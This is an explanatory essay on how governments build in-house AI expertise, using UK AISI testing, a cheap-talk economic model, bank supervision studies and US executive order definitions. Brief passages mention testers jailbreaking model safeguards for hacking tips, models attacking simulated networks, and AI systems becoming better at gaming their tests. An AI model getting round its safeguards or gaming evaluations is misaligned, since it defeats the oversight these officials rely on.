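# How governments build their own expertise on AI policy, and why people try to influence AI this way

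## What is AI expertise in government, and where is it used?

AI expertise in government is the knowledge that public officials use when they regulate AI, buy it, test it or respond when it causes harm. Some of this knowledge comes from outside consultants, academics and AI companies. In-house expertise is what a government's own staff know. Governments built up in-house expertise on medicines, aircraft and nuclear reactors over decades. They started late on AI, and much of the relevant knowledge is held by the few companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

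The result is an information asymmetry, in which the company knows much more than the government. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding document of what is now the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes this problem. At the time, few private organisations were evaluating the most advanced systems, most of those evaluations took place inside the leading companies, and nobody outside could verify the results.

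### Three kinds of expertise

Officials who handle AI need technical, policy and procedural expertise, and few people have all of it.

Technical expertise covers how developers build models, how to test them and how people misuse them. It helps officials interpret test results, since a minister who hears only about a model's success, or only about an error in the test, will misjudge the danger. In December 2026 UK AISI reported that two OpenAI models had taken over its hardest simulated company network, Zero Energy, in every run they completed. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* explains that a set-up error had given the models more access at the start than the researchers intended. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* adds that the safeguards of the public versions were off, that the network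 was smaller than a real company's, and that no security team was watching it. These conditions made the task easier than a real attack. But Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that an older OpenAI model failed the same test every time, and that the institute regards its results as the least the new models can do.

Policy expertise is knowledge of law, economics and security, such as which statute applies, who would bear the cost of a rule, and how a hostile state might react. In a January 2026 House of Lords exchange carried by Westminster Brief, a British minister described a system in which existing regulators oversee AI and take UK AISI's findings into account. Under that system, someone has to work out which regulator, if any, has power over each new danger, and machine-learning researchers aren't trained to do that.

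Procedural expertise means knowing how to get a decision through a government, including who has to agree, in what order, by what date, and whose budget pays. Civil servants mostly learn it on the job, and newcomers tend to underrate it. It takes up much of the UK government's *Policy profession standards*, whose three pillars are strategy, democracy (working with ministers and other levels of government) and delivery. In a crisis, officials need to apply a version of it quickly. *Senior officials asked to upskill on resilience competencies* (Markson, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the UK Resilience Academy, part of the Cabinet Office, published standards under which senior officials should be able to show they can anticipate, prepare for and recover from emergencies.

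A unit that lacks technical, policy or procedural skill fails, though how it fails depends on which is missing. Lawyers and experienced officials with no technical colleagues have to trust a company's account of its own model, and may write a careful rule that addresses the wrong danger. Engineers with no policy colleagues can establish that a danger is real but then recommend a remedy that no law permits. A team with no procedural skill can reach a sound answer but deliver it too late to affect the decision.

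Participants in an August 2024 roundtable on government AI hiring, held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, described the procedural failure. *Government AI Hire, Use, Buy (HUB) Roundtable Series* (Hague, Oxenstierna and Oschinski, 2025) reports that they quickly agreed the US government needed programme managers, strategists and policy analysts who understood AI, as well as technologists. Some described specialists who were hired to "do AI" with little direction and ended up on general IT work. These anonymous impressions from one day's discussion show that the problem exists but are little guide to how common it is. Britain's career system seems to produce the opposite imbalance. Officials there can change jobs too quickly, and the service undervalues subject knowledge, according to Civil Service World's *Policy professionals may face a skills gap in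 AI-augmented future*.

### Expertise and state capacity

State capacity is a government's ability to carry out what it decides. It depends on expertise, but also on money, legal powers, staff numbers and working procedures. Researchers who grade governments on AI assess several of these together. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) puts an oversight body's funding, staffing and expertise under one criterion and coordination between agencies under another. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) looks for signs such as a permanent body, a dedicated budget, a public register of the government's own AI systems and a recent inspection report. A government could have all four without employing anyone who can interpret a test of a frontier model.

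In September 2026, Britain had expertise in testing AI models but lacked the capacity to use it fully. UK AISI sees unreleased models only under voluntary agreements with their developers. That month the institute disclosed in a letter that Anthropic was keeping its Mythos 5.1 model from every organisation outside the US, and press reports said the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers pending a US review. The testers had lost no expertise, but they had no legal right to see the model. Ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access, and by October the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The US testing centre, part of the Commerce Department, has no basis in statute and too little money, according to America First Policy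 Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*.

A government can also have capacity without the right expertise. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) recounts that an influenza pandemic topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020. Officials prepared for one, but their plans did not allow for a disease that people without symptoms could spread, as they could with COVID-19. The example is imperfect because nobody could have described the new virus in advance, but the UK did have a system for pandemic preparedness, and officials had designed it for the wrong disease. Several US states may become a clearer example. They are using their legal power to regulate AI, but the Federation of American Scientists' *Emerging Technology* pages warn that they lack the specialists to put the new laws into practice.

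### The stages of policy

Political scientists usually divide policymaking into stages. The division is a simplification, but it helps to locate the people involved.

| Stage | What happens | Who usually acts |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing a problem | Someone spots a change and judges whether it matters | Technical institutes, regulators, intelligence and cyber agencies |
| Drafting options | Officials write down what the government could do, with costs and legal limits | Departments, with their lawyers and economists |
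| Internal bargaining | Departments with different interests argue over the options | Departments, the finance ministry, the leader's office as referee |
| Decision | Someone with authority chooses | Ministers or the leader; the legislature, if the choice needs a new law |
| Implementation | Staff turn the choice into guidance, purchases, tests and enforcement | Regulators, departments, agencies |
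| Review | Someone checks what happened and whether it worked | Legislative committees, auditors, technical institutes |

In practice the stages overlap. Within a few days in late 2026, the UK government was noticing one problem, legislating on another and reviewing a third. On 29 November the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, about the risks of AI that improves itself. The next day he read the letter's conclusion to a parliamentary committee, including the admission that the institute's staff "remain highly uncertain" (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). At the same hearing he announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists the committee alongside a cyber security bill, another £500 million for AI testing and cyber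 defence, and an expert-led review of a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions.

None of this proves that the letter caused the measures. Burnham had also spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind that weekend, and the attack had already forced public services offline.

### One week, one test result

In an invented case, a country with institutions much like Britain's has a technical institute that tests new models before release, under voluntary agreements. On a Monday, its cyber team finishes testing a model that a foreign company plans to release in seven days. In six of ten attempts, the model, working alone, broke into a replica of a water company's network and reached the controls for chemical dosing. No earlier model had got beyond the office computers. The timetable is realistic. Diario TI reports that UK AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra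 from 10 to 13 November 2026, and that OpenAI released the model in the middle of that month.

On Monday somebody has to judge whether the result is real. That means working out whether the testers left a way in by accident, whether the water company's staff would have noticed the intruder, and whether the model would have done better with another week of testing. A government with no technical staff has no test of its own to judge, and learns of the danger from the AI company's safety report or from the first attack. Past results also help staff interpret a new one. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has tracked the cyber abilities of AI since 2023, so its staff could say in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that the model was a step up over earlier ones. Procedural knowledge matters from that same evening. A team leader who knows whom to ring in the national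 leader's office has a meeting on Tuesday morning, instead of losing two days by sending forty pages to a shared inbox.

On Tuesday the technology department drafts options. The government could inform the company and do nothing more, ask for a delay, ask for a release to vetted customers only, order a delay, or let the release go ahead and spend the week warning water companies. A government lawyer finds that no statute allows an order. If nobody had checked, the department's paper would have recommended an order and failed on Friday, with no time to write another. An engineer asks whether the company will publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. If it does, anyone can run a copy without the company's safeguards and nobody can recall it, so restricting the release to vetted customers would be pointless. In this case the company will keep the weights private.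 An economist estimates what the water companies could fix in a week and how much it would cost.

The departments bargain through Wednesday and Thursday. The security department wants a delay. The technology department fears that the company will stop giving the institute early access, the foreign ministry expects a complaint from the company's home government, and the finance ministry wants to know who will pay for emergency work on water networks. The company assures everyone that its safeguards block requests of this kind. If nobody in government could test that claim, the company's assurance would probably end the argument. The institute's staff test the safeguards and get past them in an afternoon. That is plausible too. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, in The Indian Express, reports that a UK AISI team needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of what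 was then the newest ChatGPT.

The easiest mistake to make that week is to forget the environment department, which oversees water and has not been told anything. An experienced official calls the department on Tuesday. Without that call, its minister would object at Friday's meeting, the chair would defer the item, and the model would be released on Monday without a government decision.

In the invented case, the head of government has one page to read and fifteen minutes on Friday. If the leader asks "How sure are you?", the answer should come from someone who understands the test and does not work for the AI company. Britain has tried to keep such a person close to the prime minister. Jade Leung, whose post was announced in the UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025), splits her time between Downing Street and UK AISI. A leader without such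 an adviser may hear mostly from the company's chief executive, who will also call that week. The leader in this case asks the company for a three-week delay and has officials warn the water companies at once. The AI company offers two weeks. If it had refused, more expertise would not have helped, because the government had no power to compel it.

Implementation begins that weekend, when the cyber agency and the water regulator must tell companies what to do. How useful their instructions are depends on who writes them. After the Zero Energy result, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to patch exposed systems within hours, and to replace or disconnect old ones they could neither patch nor monitor, Diario TI reports. A regulator with no specialists would more likely have sent a letter urging vigilance. A regulator with good specialists but only two inspectors for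 forty water companies lacks capacity. It can send the right instruction and never find out who followed it.

The review comes months later, when the institute tests the model again, auditors look at the spending, and a legislative committee questions ministers. Members with good technical and legal advice ask whether the repairs worked and whether the government should have the power to order a delay. A committee of the UK Parliament raised a similar point when it asked the government whether voluntary commitments were still enough after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Without such advice, members ask only whether ministers moved quickly. The law then stays the same, and the next government to receive such a result still cannot order a delay.

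Cyber emergencies may be among the easier ones for governments to handle. Mengesha and colleagues want governments to work through imagined emergencies in advance and settle who would detect the danger, which agency would be responsible, whom it should consult and what legal powers it would need. In their pilot, they judged that existing institutions could partly handle cyber and biological emergencies but were much less ready for a loss of control over AI or for someone using AI to concentrate power. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 government capabilities they rated had no substitute, so a gap in one could make the whole response fail. They treat these numbers as tentative because they rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice.

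### The theory of change

A theory of change sets out, step by step, how an activity is expected to cause the result its backers want. Writing it down lets people check each step. Susan Acland-Hood, one of the heads of the UK's policy profession, told Civil Service World that strategy means asking officials questions such as "Do you have a theory of change that you’re anchored in?"

Some people take government jobs because they hope to influence AI, and some funders pay for others to do so. Their theory of change is that people who understand AI and work inside government will notice dangers earlier, give decision-makers sounder options and see that decisions are carried out, so governments will make better decisions on AI. A better decision is one closer to what the same ministers would choose if they knew what an AI company's engineers know. It is not necessarily stricter, and sometimes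 it would mean letting a release go ahead.

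## Why would expert officials change what a government decides?

The usual answer starts from the information asymmetry between AI companies and the state. It runs in five steps, and it can fail at any of them:

1. Good decisions on AI depend on facts about particular systems, such as what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold.
2. Companies have most of those facts and governments don't.
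3. Companies want somewhat different decisions from governments, so a government can't simply take their word.
4. Officials with the right knowledge can find out the facts for themselves, or check what a company tells them.
5. The people who decide act on what those officials say.

Few people dispute that companies hold facts that matter. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) lists what AI providers typically keep private: their choice of data, model design, weights and training procedure. Trade-secret law often protects all of these. The regulator usually has to prove that a company broke the rules, so gaps in the regulator's knowledge favour the company. Regulators know even less about systems that a company uses only in-house. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), they cannot independently establish which internal systems exist, what those systems can do or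 how staff use them. A law may entitle officials to demand documents, but they can't use that power on a company if they don't know the law covers it.

AI companies and governments have partly conflicting interests. Both want to avoid disasters such as a model poisoning a town's water. But a company collects the revenue from an early release and bears only part of the damage if something goes wrong, so it will tend to favour releasing sooner and with fewer conditions than a well-informed government would. How much a government loses by relying on a company's advice depends on how much their interests differ, and economists have a standard model for calculating that loss.

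### A model of advice from an interested party

In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel asked how much a decision-maker can learn from an adviser who knows more and wants something slightly different. Economists call this "cheap talk" because the adviser can say anything without penalty and nobody can verify it.

Suppose a government must choose how much freedom to allow a new AI model, from 0 (no release) to 1 (release without conditions). The best choice, θ, depends on how dangerous the model is. The company knows θ, but the government knows only that every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. If the government chooses a, its loss is (a − θ)², so one large mistake is worse than several small ones that add up to the same size, and being too strict is as bad as being too lax by the same amount. The company would prefer θ + b, where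 b is the company's bias, and both sides know b.

The government cannot take the company's figure for θ at face value, because the company would then report θ + b. If the government discounted the figures, the company would inflate them further, until the government could learn nothing from them. Crawford and Sobel proved that in equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its behaviour, the company reveals only which of a few ranges contains θ.

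Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007), in *Noisy talk*, work out the case of b = 0.1. There are two ranges, which meet at 0.3. When the company reports "low", the government infers that θ lies between 0 and 0.3 and chooses the midpoint, 0.15. When the company reports "high", the government chooses 0.65. If the company's model has a θ of exactly 0.3, the company would like the government to choose 0.4, which is equally far from 0.15 and 0.65, so either message suits it equally well. With a lower θ it does better by reporting "low", and with a higher θ by reporting "high". The company therefore reports truthfully, but the government learns only which of the two ranges θ is in.

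Applying the same condition at every boundary makes each range longer than the one below it by 4b. N ranges fit between 0 and 1 only if 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1, so a larger bias means fewer credible messages. Once b reaches 0.25, the company can't credibly say anything. Within a range of length L, the government's average squared error is L²/12. Averaging over all the ranges gives its expected loss:

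1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3

The first term is what the government would lose if the ranges were equal, and the second is the additional loss when they are unequal. *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (Jain and Roy, 2026) applies the formula to a treasury advised by spending agencies that want bigger budgets, so the problem can also arise within government.

If the government has no information, N is 1 and the loss is 1/12, or 0.083. If b is 0.1, the company can send two messages, and its advice reduces the loss to 0.021 + 0.010, or 0.031. If the government instead let the company decide, the company would always choose θ + 0.1, and the loss would be 0.1², or 0.01.

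So self-regulation does three times better than advice from the same company. Most of what the company knows never reaches the government as advice, but the company uses all of it when making the decision itself. The government's only loss is then a small, constant bias toward what the company wants. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein 2002) shows that, more generally, a decision-maker should hand over control rather than ask for advice, as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the decision-maker's own uncertainty.

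When b = 0.3, the ranking changes. Advice conveys no information, so the loss stays at 0.083, while the loss under self-regulation is 0.09. The government would do slightly better by choosing 0.5 every time, without asking anyone, than by allowing self-regulation.

This is a problem for people whose only argument for in-house expertise is that companies are biased. If the bias is small, in-house expertise has to outperform self-regulation, which is hard to do.

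### How good an in-house expert has to be

Suppose the government employs an expert who shares its goals but knows less than the company. If the government acts on the expert's estimate, its expected loss is the expert's average squared error. The square root of that loss is the expert's typical error on the 0-to-1 scale. The table shows how small the error has to be.

| Company's bias (b) | Credible messages | Loss with company advice | Loss with self-regulation | Typical error needed to beat advice | Typical error needed to beat self-regulation |
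|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 | 0.0025 | below 0.13 | below 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.01 | below 0.18 | below 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.061 | 0.04 | below 0.25 | below 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 1 (no information) | 0.083 | 0.09 | below 0.29 | below 0.3 |

An official who knows nothing and always recommends 0.5 has a typical error of 0.29, so when the company's bias (b) is 0.3, an official with any real knowledge does better than both alternatives. When the bias is smaller, the expert does better than self-regulation only if their typical error is smaller than the company's bias.

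An official needs much less expertise to improve on the company's advice than to improve on self-regulation. At b = 0.1, an official who can tell only which half of the scale θ lies in reduces the loss to 0.021, compared with 0.031 under the company's two messages. The official does better because the halves are equal, whereas the company's "high" message covers 70% of the scale. To improve on self-regulation, the official would have to tell which third of the scale θ lies in, which would reduce the loss to 0.009.

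The value of b for a real AI company is unknown, and it must vary with the question. A company and a government both want to know whether a test had a bug, but their interests are likely to differ much more over whether to hold back a flagship model for three months while a rival launches. In-house experts are therefore most useful on the questions where the company has the most to lose, and a government with few of them should probably assign them to those questions.

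In practice a government would listen to both its own expert and the company, and this can leave it worse off than listening to the company alone. *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information* (Moreno de Barreda, 2010) models a decision-maker that has an imperfect estimate of its own. The company expects that estimate to pull the decision back towards the truth, which makes exaggeration safer, so its messages become less informative. With b = 0.05 and no government estimate, the company can credibly report which of three ranges the truth is in, with boundaries at 0.13 and 0.47. If the government has an estimate whose errors have a standard deviation of 0.3, the boundaries move to 0.09 and 0.39, so the top range, already the widest, gets wider. The government does better with its own expert than without one only if the standard deviation is below 0.1735.

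That result depends on the model's assumptions. Moreno de Barreda notes that the decision-maker always gains from extra information in a related model by Lai, and that a strongly risk-averse adviser may say more when the government has its own estimate. Still, the result is a reason to doubt the value of a single token specialist.

### What the model leaves out

For AI, the model's biggest omission is evidence. The company in the model can only talk, but a real company can hand over test logs or the AI system itself. In *Lecture 4* of a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Wolitzky (2024) distinguishes cheap talk from models with verifiable information, in which what an adviser can show depends on what is true. When information is verifiable, a company with reassuring results has a reason to share them, and a government can draw conclusions when a company doesn't.

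But evidence helps only a government that can interpret it. Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, point out that a regulator can require transparency and still be unable to judge whether a system is transparent. This is a better argument for in-house expertise than the table. An expert who can run the tests and read the logs can check the company's claims as well as supply a rival estimate.

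Such checks have limits. Officials who can't see inside a model have to infer its behaviour from a finite set of tests, which adds statistical uncertainty to their existing lack of information. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) draws on a distinction between experts who can build a system and those who know enough to discuss it credibly with its builders. AI governance relies on the second kind of expertise, which may stop being enough as systems become more opaque and better at gaming their tests.

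Frontier AI systems are opaque to the companies that develop them too. In the model, the adviser knows θ exactly, but no frontier developer does. If the company's own estimate had a typical error of 0.1, unrelated to its bias, the expected loss from self-regulation at b = 0.1 would be 0.02 instead of 0.01.

Other omissions make company advice look worse than it is. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) analyses a government and an adviser who deal with each other repeatedly. The adviser can then report truthfully in return for a compromise that moves the decision at most halfway towards what the adviser wants. At b = 0.1 the government would lose at most 0.0025, and few in-house experts could match that. The type of decision also matters. In *Accept or Reject?*, Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2014) found that for a yes-or-no decision, advice works as well as handing the decision to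 the adviser if the adviser's bias is small. Whether to permit a release can be such a decision, but which conditions to attach is not.

Human advisers are also often more candid than the theory predicts, according to laboratory experiments cited in *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026). The paper also tested eight AI models as advisers. Most announced the true value plus their bias, which a listener who knows the bias can subtract. At a bias of 0.12, the models averaged 0.82 on a scale where 1 means full disclosure, compared with the 0.18 that the theory predicts. A company with a release date to meet and legal risks to manage has more at stake than a laboratory volunteer, so these results are limited evidence of how candid companies would be.

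A government might hope to learn more by asking several companies. Wolitzky shows that a decision-maker can get honest advice from two advisers by responding to any disagreement between them with a choice that both dislike. This works less well when the advisers are biased in the same direction. Moreno de Barreda cites Krishna and Morgan's result that, when such advisers are consulted in turn, the decision-maker can do no better than ignore the more biased one. AI companies disagree about many things, but their biases about the burden of regulation probably often point the same way.

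US judges understand an agency's subject far less well than the agency does, but they can still review its decisions, partly by checking whether it gave its reasons and considered the whole record. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, argues that such procedural requirements can partly make up for an overseer's lack of understanding. A government could likewise demand written reasons from an AI company. That would expose a company that had skipped a test, but probably not one that had run a badly designed test and explained it well.

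### Why officials become experts

The discussion so far assumes that the government already has experts. Gailmard and Patty (2007), in *Slackers and Zealots*, asked why an official would make the effort to become one. Much of what officials know, such as how an agency's records work or the fine points of a policy, is worth far less in any other job. An official who spends years learning it may lose the post or see the knowledge used for policies he or she opposes.

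Their model covers two periods and has a legislature and an official. The legislature sets the official's discretion, meaning how far policy may move from a fixed point. Some officials, the "zealots", care about the outcome, while the "slackers" care only about pay and effort. The official decides whether to invest in expertise. Officials who invest learn the circumstances that will shape the result before they choose a policy, and the rest have to guess. The official then decides whether to stay. One who wants to stay keeps the job with some probability, which represents job security.

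Either nobody becomes an expert and nobody stays long, or only the zealots invest in expertise and make a career of it. Slackers never invest, because the reward for expertise is discretion, which they have no use for. Officials need job security because the benefits of expertise take time to arrive, but they also need discretion, because security alone gives them no reason to learn.

An expert civil service is therefore never quite neutral. The expert in the table shared the government's aims exactly, but Gailmard and Patty's experts have their own aims and use their discretion to pursue them. The resulting loss can be small. By the cheap-talk formula, an official who knows θ exactly and has a bias of 0.05 produces a loss of 0.016 as an adviser and only 0.0025 as the person who decides. Giving that official discretion rewards learning and also puts the knowledge to better use. The loss increases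 if the official's bias grows, for instance through capture, the steering of a public body by those it oversees.

The argument applies only partly to AI specialists. Gailmard and Patty limit it to knowledge that loses value outside the job, noting that the wider labour market already rewards portable skills. A machine-learning engineer arrives with skills that companies will pay for, but knowing how to get a test result to a minister before a release date is much closer to the job-specific knowledge they describe. Their results hold as long as some of an official's expertise is specific to the job, so a government that hires engineers for two years and gives them nothing to decide shouldn't expect them to learn how it works. Cameron, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016) conclude that the pay and promotion rules that encourage officials to invest in expertise are quite different where private employers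 also value it.

### Evidence from bank supervision

Theoretical models can show that expertise could affect government decisions, but to test whether it does, researchers need cases in which a government's expertise changed and little else did. Bank supervision offers cases close to this. Banks, like AI companies, know more about their own risks than any official does, and they keep records that economists can study years later.

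The clearest case began in 1983, when one of the regional bodies that supervised American savings and loan associations, or thrifts, moved from Little Rock, Arkansas, to Dallas. Most of its supervisors refused to go. Bank Director's *When All the Examiners Left* reports that 37 of the 48 supervision staff left, and that the two remaining field agents had to cover almost 500 thrifts across 550,000 square miles. Recruitment was slow. In 1986 the national regulator brought in 250 supervisors and examiners from other districts for an intensive six-week effort, according to slides by Kandrac and Schlusche, two economists at the US Federal Reserve.

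In *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, Kandrac and Schlusche (2021) compared the thrifts that had lost their supervisors with thrifts elsewhere. The rules were identical, so differences in regulation could not explain the results. The unsupervised thrifts made riskier loans, grew faster and relied more on low-quality capital. More of them failed, and the failures cost more, partly because officials took longer to close insolvent institutions. In a 2017 version of the study, they report that the extra risk-taking stopped after the emergency examiners arrived. To test whether the local economy was the cause, they also looked at otherwise similar institutions that answered to a different supervisor, and in a 2018 draft they found none of these patterns there.

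This is good evidence that supervisors change what companies do, even when the law stays the same. It is weaker evidence about expertise, because the district lost nearly all its staff along with their experience, and the study can't separate the two effects. A near-total collapse is also a poor guide to what a government gains by adding ten specialists to a working team.

*The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* examines less extreme differences by comparing matched banks, some of which got more attention from supervisors because of their rank. The more closely supervised banks held safer loans and were less sensitive to downturns, with no loss of growth or profit. If that carried over to AI, closer oversight might cost companies less than they fear. But here too the researchers measured how much attention supervisors gave, not how much supervisors knew.

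The closest parallel to AI testing is how regulators have treated banks' own risk models. Regulators require banks to fund themselves partly with capital, money that absorbs losses before depositors suffer, and to hold more of it against riskier assets. Basel II, a 2004 international agreement, let large banks use internal models to estimate how risky their loans were. GlobalCapital's *Basel isn’t trying to fix bank models, it wants them gone* says supervisors were supposed to spot-check the models and otherwise leave the banks alone. Banks had a motive to underestimate their risks, because lower estimates allowed them to hold less capital.

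Mariathasan and Merrouche (2014) examined what happened when regulators approved such models, using data on 115 banks in 21 countries from 2004 to 2010 (the period given in VoxEU's summary, *Capital adequacy and hidden risk*). After approval, the banks' reported risk fell relative to their assets. Better measurement could explain some of this, but the fall was steepest among banks that were short of capital, in countries where supervisors' legal position was weak, and where supervisors had many such banks to watch. Mariathasan and Merrouche concluded that part of the decline was strategic, with banks shaping their models to report less risk.

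The study supports the conclusion that companies allowed to measure their own risks report lower ones, especially when their overseers are weak or overstretched. It doesn't show that regulators who couldn't check banks' models let the 2008 financial crisis happen. IEA's *Basel RWA and rules of thumb in risk management* reports the banking industry's defence that most banks began using these models only in 2008, too late to have caused the crash. The industry has an obvious interest in saying so, but the timing still weakens the case for blaming the models.

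The bank studies are solid evidence that overseers affect companies' behaviour, but only indirect evidence that knowledgeable overseers do it better. AI specialists may also be able to achieve less at present than the bank examiners did. The examiners had legal powers and long experience of recognising bad loans, while the staff of UK AISI rely on voluntary access to a technology that changes every few months.

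### Do leaders listen?

A sceptic might still expect little from expert officials, because leaders ignore advice they don't like. They can also get rid of the advisers, as the US Congress did in 1995 when it stopped funding its Office of Technology Assessment. In the cheap-talk model, the government always acts on what it learns, so the model doesn't account for this problem.

In the model, a stubborn leader makes an expert much less useful. Suppose an in-house expert knows θ exactly, but the leader rejects any advice to go below 0.3, because restrictions that tight would anger the industry, and chooses 0.5 instead. The leader ignores the expert in only 30% of cases, but those are the dangerous ones. The expected loss rises from zero to 0.039, which cancels nearly half the benefit of having a perfect expert.

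The same leader would presumably ignore a company's warning too. At b = 0.1, a leader who disregards the company's "low" message and chooses 0.5 faces a loss of 0.068, so the expert is still the better adviser. But self-regulation doesn't depend on the leader listening, and its loss is 0.01. The sceptic is right that expert advisers are a poor investment when companies and governments want nearly the same thing and leaders ignore bad news. At b = 0.3, the loss from self-regulation is 0.09, and even an expert whom the leader often ignores is worth having.

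The main reply is that many decisions never reach a leader. No minister had to approve each judgement of the examiners who arrived in 1986, yet the thrifts stopped adding risk. Officials also decide which options a minister sees and how a rule works in practice. This reply is weaker where officials have less power, which is another reason to take Gailmard and Patty's point about discretion seriously.

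Advice can also influence a government after leaders first reject it. Leaders find a written warning harder to ignore once it is public. A proposal that a minister rejects in March may also be the only one ready in October, when a policy window opens (a short period in which a normally blocked decision becomes possible). Neither publication nor good timing guarantees influence, but UK AISI has to depend on them far more than the bank examiners did, because it cannot order a company to delay a release.

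## How does policy work itself build expertise?

Gailmard and Patty's model explains why an official might bother to become an expert, but not how. Officials do much of their learning on the job. They find out what they don't know about AI when they have to define it in a rule, defend that rule to colleagues, put the rule into practice or use AI themselves. How much they learn depends on what they already know.

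### Absorptive capacity

Cohen and Levinthal (1990) named this dependence in *Absorptive Capacity*, a paper about firms. They defined a firm's absorptive capacity as its ability to recognise the value of outside information, take it in and use it, and argued that this ability comes largely from related knowledge the firm already has. Individuals learn in the same way. In one experiment they cite, students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned Lisp much more effectively than students for whom Lisp was their first programming language.

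Officials who have tested models themselves learn more from an AI company's safety report. They would notice, for example, if the company had spent only an hour trying to break its own safeguards.

An agency whose staff lack relevant background can't fully make up for it by hiring one expert. Cohen and Levinthal describe "gatekeepers", who follow outside developments and explain them to colleagues. The colleagues still need enough background to understand the explanation, and a single gatekeeper works badly when a technology is changing fast and nobody knows which part of the organisation will need the information.

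This applies to governments only by analogy. A firm that misses a new technology loses sales, but an agency can miss one for years without noticing.

### Writing definitions

President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), issued on 30 October, made much of the US government learn about AI at once. Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office, counted more than 100 requirements in the order, with deadlines of 30 to 540 days, in *Agencies Are Implementing Management and Personnel Requirements* (2024). The Commerce Department had 90 days to make developers of the largest models report on their work and 270 days to issue guidelines for testing. Other agencies had to write guidance, run pilots and plan recruitment. Many of these agencies already lacked staff and money, according to Axios' *AI executive order looms over underfunded agencies* (2024).

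Rules need more precise terms than a minister's speech, which can refer to "powerful AI", because a company's lawyer has to be able to work out whether a rule applies. The order's main category was the "dual-use foundation model". Such a model has at least tens of billions of parameters, learns from broad data, works in many contexts, and performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. One of the order's examples is helping a non-expert make a biological weapon.

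A developer can't apply that definition before training, because it doesn't yet know what the model will be able to do. The drafters therefore added numerical thresholds, to apply until Commerce produced better ones. Developers had to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data was mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters had to report those capable of 10²⁰ operations a second.

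The numbers are consistent, since a cluster right at the threshold would need 10⁶ seconds, about twelve days, to perform 10²⁶ operations at its theoretical maximum speed, and about a month at 40% of that speed. Officials would therefore have learned from the cluster reports who could train a reportable model within weeks. The wording is less consistent, since a model trained mainly on biological sequences has hardly learned from "broad data". Computing power is also only a rough guide to danger, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less of it. The order required Commerce to keep its criteria up to date, so somebody there had to go on understanding them. In September 2024 the department proposed a permanent reporting rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*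 (2024).

Even defining "AI" was difficult. GAO found that two recent federal statutes define it differently. When agencies had to list their uses of AI, two included systems they later decided weren't AI, according to another GAO audit. Making the list exposed a disagreement that a general policy statement could have hidden.

A later order based its definition on tested ability instead of computing power. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, gave agencies 60 days to define a "covered frontier model" using classified tests of its cyber abilities. Tested ability is closer to the danger than computing power is, but officials can write such a definition only if someone in government can run the tests.

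### Arguing for a policy inside government

Officials gain much of their procedural expertise through internal advocacy, which means persuading colleagues to support a policy. If a minister returns an official's submission and asks whether the finance ministry supports it, the official will call the finance ministry before writing the next one.

Jennifer Pahlka (2024), a former US deputy chief technology officer, gave a Senate committee a less encouraging example in *Harnessing AI to Improve Government Services and Customer Experience*. Jez Humble, a technologist in government, tried to buy cloud computing, which customers pay for as they use it, but the contracting officer needed a fixed quantity. After two hours of analogies, the officer explained, "We put in an order for 100 sandbags, we get 100 sandbags." Humble eventually bought the service, on worse terms than a private company would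 get. He presumably learned a lot about federal contracting, but Pahlka complains that he spent most of his time in government on battles like this one.

To bid for money to address a concern about AI, officials have to work out how many staff and how much funding they need. Wang, Suzgun and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates*, looked for such bids in 266 federal agencies' budget requests for 2025. Only 94 agencies mentioned AI activities, and 60 of those gave the activities a separate budget line. The Defense Department requested $435 million for its chief digital and AI officer. Elsewhere, the average request for a chief AI officer's work was $270,000, enough for perhaps one or two specialists.

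This is partly because federal budgeting starts about eighteen months before the financial year. Work on the 2025 requests began around April 2023, half a year before Biden signed the order. An official who understands this calendar knows that a new AI duty may have no dedicated funding for its first year or two.

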